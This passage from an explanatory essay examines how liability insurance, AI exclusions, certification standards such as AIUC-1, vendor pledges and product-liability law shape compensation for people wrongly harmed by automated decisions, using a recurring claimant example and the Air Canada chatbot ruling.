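In the last row, the vendor saves the excess and a quarter of the other 90,000 euros, so the checks are barely worth buying. A higher excess or a larger z would give the vendor a stronger reason to buy them, but would also leave it with more of the risk it wanted to insure.

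### When an apology needs the insurer's consent

A deployer that discovers an error can limit the harm by admitting it and compensating people at once, but its insurance may require it to wait. Under Hiscox's 2021 wording, a policyholder needs the insurer's written consent before it accepts liability, offers a settlement or pays anyone. Argo Global's *IT professional indemnity policy wording* (2017) has a similar rule that also covers promises. Hiscox issued a new technology wording in 2025 (*Professional indemnity for technology companies*, 2025), but such clauses are common in liability insurance.

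Insurers have a good reason to require their consent before a company admits fault or settles a claim. Otherwise, a company that wants to keep a customer could be generous with the insurer's money, or concede a claim that it would have won.

These clauses don't stop a deployer from reversing a decision. Maria's agency could resume her payments without admitting that it owes her damages, because she was entitled to the benefit. A letter explaining that the software had confused her with another woman would come closer to an admission, so a cautious lawyer might advise leaving the explanation out. Maria would then get her money without learning that her file needed correcting. Under a 2006 law in England and Wales, an apology or offer of redress is not in itself an admission of negligence, but an offer made without the insurer's consent could still breach the policy.

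A company that pays customers without its insurer's consent can face only a modest loss of cover. Hiscox may reduce its payment only by the amount that this breach of the policy cost it. If a company pays customers 50,000 euros without permission, and the insurer could have settled for 40,000, the company risks losing 10,000 euros of cover. If the early payment prevented a lawsuit, the company may lose nothing. But it can't be sure of that when it decides whether to pay, so waiting for consent will often look safer.

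Some policies pay to correct errors early. Hiscox's *Professional indemnity for marketing advertising and communications companies* (2019) covers the cost of putting an error right before anyone claims, if the policyholder gets consent first, or spends the money within 10 days of learning of the error and satisfies the insurer later. The policyholder must also show that the error would probably have led to a covered claim for more than the correction cost. Chubb's *PremierTech2, Policy Schedule & Wording* lists an optional extension for "Loss Mitigation Expenses".

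Cover of this kind works badly when few of the people affected would complain. Suppose an error affects 1,000 customers and correcting it for all of them costs 50,000 euros. If 100 of them would otherwise claim 3,000 euros each, the insurer saves money by paying for the correction, because the claims would total 300,000 euros. If only ten would claim, the insurer expects to pay 30,000 euros and has no financial reason to spend 50,000 on the correction, even though the error has harmed just as many people.

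Policies can also affect whether a company looks for errors. Hiscox's 2021 wording excludes problems that the company knew about, or should have known about, before Hiscox agreed to insure it. A vendor whose audit finds a fault should report it under its current policy, because a later policy may not cover it. The words "should have known" reduce the benefit of not looking for faults, but an insurer may find it hard to prove what a careful company would have noticed.

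### The AI exclusions of 2026

Until recently, most business policies didn't mention AI at all. Insurers covered losses involving AI because nothing in the policy excluded them, an arrangement that coverage lawyers call "silent AI", according to Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, lists what each removes from general liability cover:

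| ISO form | What the insurer no longer covers if it arises from generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work |

Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of the third form, applies to any machine-learning system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". That includes a language model that writes refusal letters, but not a program that matches names by a fixed rule. A model that only produces a risk score is harder to classify, because a court would have to decide whether a score is a "response". The phrase "arising out of" could also lead to disputes if a language model wrote the letter but a clerk had entered the wrong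 income.

These three forms would make little difference to someone like Maria, because she lost money and general liability insurance mainly covers injury, damage and wrongs such as defamation. Professional indemnity cover matters more for wrong decisions, and it is changing too. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) reports research by the broker Willis, which found that between January 2025 and January 2026 professional liability insurers went from not mentioning AI to using either express AI terms or absolute exclusions.

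S&P Global reports that AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI claims. Insure Your Agent's *Does my business insurance cover AI errors?* (2026) quotes one exclusion that applies to the use of AI "by any person or entity". If a court read those words literally, a deployer could lose cover because a supplier had used AI without telling it. A filing only allows an insurer to use an exclusion, but a lawyer who defends clients in coverage disputes told Jergler that the rise in filings was probably a prelude to wider use.

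A policy that doesn't mention AI may still not cover an automated decision. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Old policies for new technology*, points out that some liability policies are written for human decision-makers and may not clearly cover a system that acts without human input. A deployer might then find it easier to claim if an employee had approved the decision, even after a ten-second glance, which would give it another reason to hire reviewers only to sign off on decisions.

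### What specialist insurers ask about human review

Other insurers now cover AI explicitly. CFC (2026) has added AI terms to its main policies, including cover for invented output and for *model drift*, a change in a system's performance over time. CFC's technology policy covers claims over discriminatory outcomes and unexplainable AI decisions, according to its *AI claims case study*. Armilla AI sells standalone AI liability policies with limits of up to $25 million, each with an independent certification of the system. Harbor, a startup that raised $10 million in October, wants to monitor a company's AI agents, block their bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

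Insurers disagree on how much human oversight to expect. In Insurance Business' *Hiscox launches first affirmative AI liability cover in UK market*, a speaker discussing the new policy calls human oversight "still essential" and says liability stays with the user. Phil Dawson, head of AI policy at Armilla, told TPI Media Group that the whole purpose of advanced AI is to "substantially replace human assistance and oversight in decisions".

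The most detailed public requirements come from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup that certifies and insures AI agents. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which it sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, contains its full standard, AIUC-1. The standard separates controls that a company *should* have from those it *may* have:

| Control | Status |
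|---|---|
| Define high-risk outputs and detect them automatically | Should |
| Set up a process for people to review those outputs | May |
| Limit which actions an AI agent can take, and log them | Should |
| Require a person to approve sensitive actions | May |
| Have outsiders test for harmful or invented outputs every three months | Should |

A company could therefore have software that flags a risky output without a documented process for anyone to review it. *Flag high risk outputs*, a spring 2026 listing on myctrl.tools, marks even the flagging requirement as optional. The outside tests examine the AI system and don't measure how many errors the human reviewers catch. AIUC-1 calls for plans to remedy substantial customer losses caused by invented outputs, but it has no separate requirement for an appeal.

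This may be a sensible choice for an insurer. If human review often fails, limiting what an agent can do may prevent more losses than adding a reviewer. But a certificate based on these controls gives someone like Maria very little information about whether anyone will examine her case.

### Whether insurers act as private regulators

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a study by AIUC whose co-authors include researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, argues that insurance has helped new technologies spread by pricing risk, limiting losses and promoting good practice. Its precedents include Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products for safety, and the Closed Claims Project, which studies malpractice cases in anaesthesia to find the causes of injuries. An insurer with many similar customers could notice a recurring fault that each customer sees only once. It can also change its terms every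 year without waiting for legislation.

AIUC stands to profit if this argument persuades people. Its study estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in policies that don't mention them. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some in the industry call the warnings overblown and see them as part of a campaign to sell new products.

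AIUC also writes the standard, tests the systems, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, roles that a regulator would probably keep apart. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when agencies took payment from the companies they rated and gave some of them inflated ratings. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money themselves if a certified agent caused losses. This distinguishes AIUC from a rating agency, provided it keeps a large enough share of the risk. AIUC's customers also choose their own auditors and decide which agent to submit. AIUC itself warns that reliance on a few certifiers can lead to "correlated false confidence".

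According to Lyons, cyber insurance went through a similar change about twenty years ago, when insurers excluded hacking losses from ordinary policies and began selling dedicated ones. Its record as a form of regulation is mixed. For years, many insurers competed on price and asked fairly little about customers' security. They raised prices and began to insist on measures such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, only after ransomware losses surged around 2020. Insurers can therefore change how companies behave, but it is difficult to separate the effect of their demands from other improvements in security over the same period.

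Insurers also often rely on what customers tell them. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a cyber policy after a ransomware attack. It alleged that the customer, International Control Services, had claimed to use multi-factor authentication widely but used it only for its firewall. The customer agreed to cancel the policy. A deployer that tells its insurer that a person reviews every refusal could also lose its cover if its logs show that reviewers approved refusals in ten seconds. Cancelling the policy would enforce the insurer's condition but leave the deployer with less money to compensate people.

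AI risks are harder to price than many older ones. In *The new liability surface of AI agents*, the actuary Li points to sparse records of what agents did and to behaviour that varies between runs. Many deployers also depend on the same few models, so one fault could cause losses for all of them at once.

Even an insurer that prices the risk perfectly will consider only the harm that leads to claims. If few of the people affected sue, the insurer has little reason to demand an expensive fix, and it might reduce its losses just as well by making it harder to complain.

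### Air Canada and its chatbot

A deployer can't normally escape liability by blaming its software. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot said he could book at full price and apply for the discount within 90 days. But the airline didn't give this discount after travel, as another page on its website explained. Moffatt relied on the chatbot's answer when he booked, and Air Canada later refused him the refund.

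Insure Your Agent reports that in February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's misrepresentation to a customer, Moffatt. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and saw no reason why Moffatt should have had to check one part of the airline's website against another. It awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

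The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned wrong information rather than an automated decision. But it puts the loss on the party that chose the chatbot and could correct it. An award this small would normally fall well below a large company's insurance excess, so the company would pay it itself. One such award wouldn't justify spending much on a better chatbot, unless the company expects many more customers to claim.

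### Vendors, warranties and signatures

A deployer that has to pay for an error may try to recover the money from its vendor, but an indemnity covers the loss only up to its cap. If the vendor charges 200,000 euros a year and limits its indemnity to a year's fees, an error that costs the deployer 1 million euros leaves it with 800,000 euros to pay. Accepting a low cap can also cause trouble with the deployer's own insurer if the policy has a term like the one in Hiscox's 2021 wording, which requires policyholders to make sure that their contracts don't unduly limit the insurer's right to recover money from others.

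A *performance warranty* is a promise that a system will meet a stated standard. Armilla AI provides these warranties for AI software. They can protect a buyer whose system performs worse than promised, but a standard for average performance still allows individual errors. If a vendor warrants 95% accuracy, the system can make 500 mistakes in 10,000 decisions without breaching the warranty, and the mistake in Maria's case could be one of them.

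A professional who signs for a result gives a more personal guarantee. If a solicitor's advice is wrong, the client can sue the firm, whose compulsory insurance usually covers the claim. The SRA, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, drafted changes to the compulsory insurance terms to make clear that insurers could not use cyber exclusions to remove cover for civil liability on the ground that a firm had used "automated technology". Its examples were tax calculators and auto-generated advice. The SRA left the term undefined so that it could apply to later technology.

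The solicitor's signature offers more protection than the caseworker's click because she can refuse to sign and is insured, but it doesn't guarantee that she read the advice. Suppose she earns 50 euros for each signature, one document in 1,000 contains an error that costs the client 10,000 euros, and clients can prove half of these errors. Signing unread then costs her and her insurer an average of 5 euros a document. If proper checking takes 30 euros' worth of her time, she has no financial reason to do it, although professional discipline and the risk to her reputation may change that. The client gets a useful right to compensation for provable errors, but may not get a second opinion on the advice.

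### Reversing the payment first

Payment card systems reverse a disputed transaction first and settle the dispute later. Suppose a shop's software charges a customer twice and its chatbot refuses a refund. The customer can dispute the payment with her bank, which may credit her account while it investigates. In a *chargeback*, her bank takes the money back from the shop's bank, which takes it from the shop. The shop can accept the loss or send evidence that the charge was valid. If the banks still disagree, the card network can decide.

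In a chargeback, the shop has to justify keeping the money, whereas under Robodebt people had to disprove a debt or face collection. Chargebacks can work quickly because the amount is known, the payment is reversible and the shop's bank can pay if the shop can't. A similar system would work better for a wrongly stopped benefit than for a deleted account whose contents are gone.

Shops usually pay a fee for each chargeback, and those with too many can face penalties or lose the right to accept cards. They can't always pass the cost on to an insurer, since Hiscox's 2021 policy wording excludes chargebacks. This gives them a strong reason to prevent disputes, but some customers dispute charges they know are valid. A shop may respond by using stricter fraud software, which refuses honest customers. Chargebacks don't help those customers, because they made no payment for a bank to reverse.

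### What the EU Product Liability Directive adds

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, gives some injured people a claim against the manufacturer even if it promised them nothing. It treats software, including AI, as a product. The injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but must still prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them. Bauer notes that the directive helps the injured person with evidence. Courts can order disclosure and, in some cases, presume a defect or a causal link, including when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

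The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, and discrimination or a breach of privacy is not enough by itself for a claim. It applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

Maria's lost benefit is a financial loss, so she couldn't use the directive to recover it. The same applies when software wrongly refuses someone a loan or a job. Maria might have a claim if defective software had caused her a medically recognised psychological injury. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to deal with problems of evidence in other claims, but withdrew it from its work programme in February 2025 and has not replaced it. For most wrong decisions about money, people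 still depend on national law, an appeal or somebody's promise to pay.

### Why a pledge can signal quality

A buyer often can't tell a careful vendor from a careless one, because both say that their software is accurate and that people check it. A vendor can make these claims more believable by promising to pay a fixed sum whenever a decision proves wrong. The promise costs a careless vendor more, since its decisions are wrong more often.

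Suppose a wrong decision costs the customer v, and the customer can prove the failure with probability t. If the vendor pledges L, the customer receives tL on average for each failure. Full compensation on average therefore requires

L ≥ v/t

If the loss is 10,000 euros and the chance of proving it is 50%, the pledge must be 20,000 euros. If better records raised that chance to 80%, 12,500 euros would be enough. Similarly, the Medicare contractors lose a fee after a successful appeal, but this is a weak deterrent because few refusals are ever reversed on appeal.

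If a share f of the vendor's decisions fail, the pledge costs it ftL per decision on average. With a pledge L of 20,000 euros and t = 0.5, a vendor with a 1% failure rate pays an average of 100 euros per decision, and one with a 10% failure rate pays 1,000. If customers will pay 300 euros more for a decision with the pledge, only the first vendor can afford to offer it.

Besides this lower limit on the pledge, Bauer sets out two upper limits, the vendor's available capital and the amount that courts will enforce. He runs his compliance firm and sells a book on related work. He chose the values in his model from legal sources and earlier work rather than estimating them from data. The lower limit follows from simple arithmetic, but his broader predictions depend on those values.

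The table applies both upper limits to the same example:

| What the customer can collect | Average compensation per failure | Highest failure rate at which offering the pledge pays |
|---|---|---|
| The full 20,000 | 10,000 | 3% |
| 10,000, because the court enforces only the actual loss | 5,000 | 6% |
| 2,000, because the vendor has no more money | 1,000 | 30% |

In the second row, customers recover only half their losses on average, and vendors with twice the failure rate can offer the same pledge. In the last row, almost any vendor can offer it, so customers learn almost nothing from it.

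In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell analysed the problem of parties too poor to pay for the harm they cause. A company can't lose more than it has, so if it could cause much more harm than its assets would cover, the threat of liability gives it too little reason to take care. Software makes this worse by failing in many cases at once. A vendor with 1 million euros that pledges 20,000 euros for each proven failure can pay 50 claims in full. If one fault produces 2,500 proven failures, the vendor can pay only 400 euros per claim.

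Courts differ in how far they enforce a pledge that exceeds the actual loss. Since a 2015 ruling, English courts have enforced such a clause unless it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the party it protects. American law ties the sum more closely to the loss. In England, a customer might argue that it has a legitimate interest in the vendor keeping people who can step in when the AI fails, but Bauer knows of no court that has accepted this argument. The vendor and customer could try to avoid these limits by making the payment part of the basic bargain rather than a penalty for breaking it.

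The chance of proof, t, may also be lower than it looks. If the customer checks the vendor's AI with another system built on the same underlying model, both may make the same mistake. Suppose this reduces t from 0.5 to 0.4. The pledge then has to rise from 20,000 to 25,000 euros. A large pledge also gives the vendor more reason to dispute each failure, and it may tempt some people to invent failures, since even a 20,000-euro pledge pays a customer twice a proven loss of 10,000 euros. Someone independent therefore needs to decide what counts as a failure.

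An insurer could supply the money that a small vendor lacks. *Insured Agents* (Hu and Chen, 2025) proposes a market in which insurers back AI agents, so that users don't have to check an agent's collateral themselves. But if the insurer pays every pledge and charges careful and careless vendors the same premium, both can afford to make the pledge. Bauer makes the same point about insurers that don't monitor the companies they cover. Customers would have a better chance of being paid, but the pledge would no longer help them choose a careful vendor.

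Maria would benefit directly only if the vendor made its pledge to claimants as well as to the agency. Suppose a false match costs a claimant three months of benefit, or 1,800 euros, and one in ten affected claimants can prove the mistake. The pledge would have to be 18,000 euros per proven mistake for the vendor to pay as much as claimants lose. If the vendor instead had to pay claimants 1,800 euros for every false match found by an independent check, and the check found them all, they would be fully compensated without having to prove anything.
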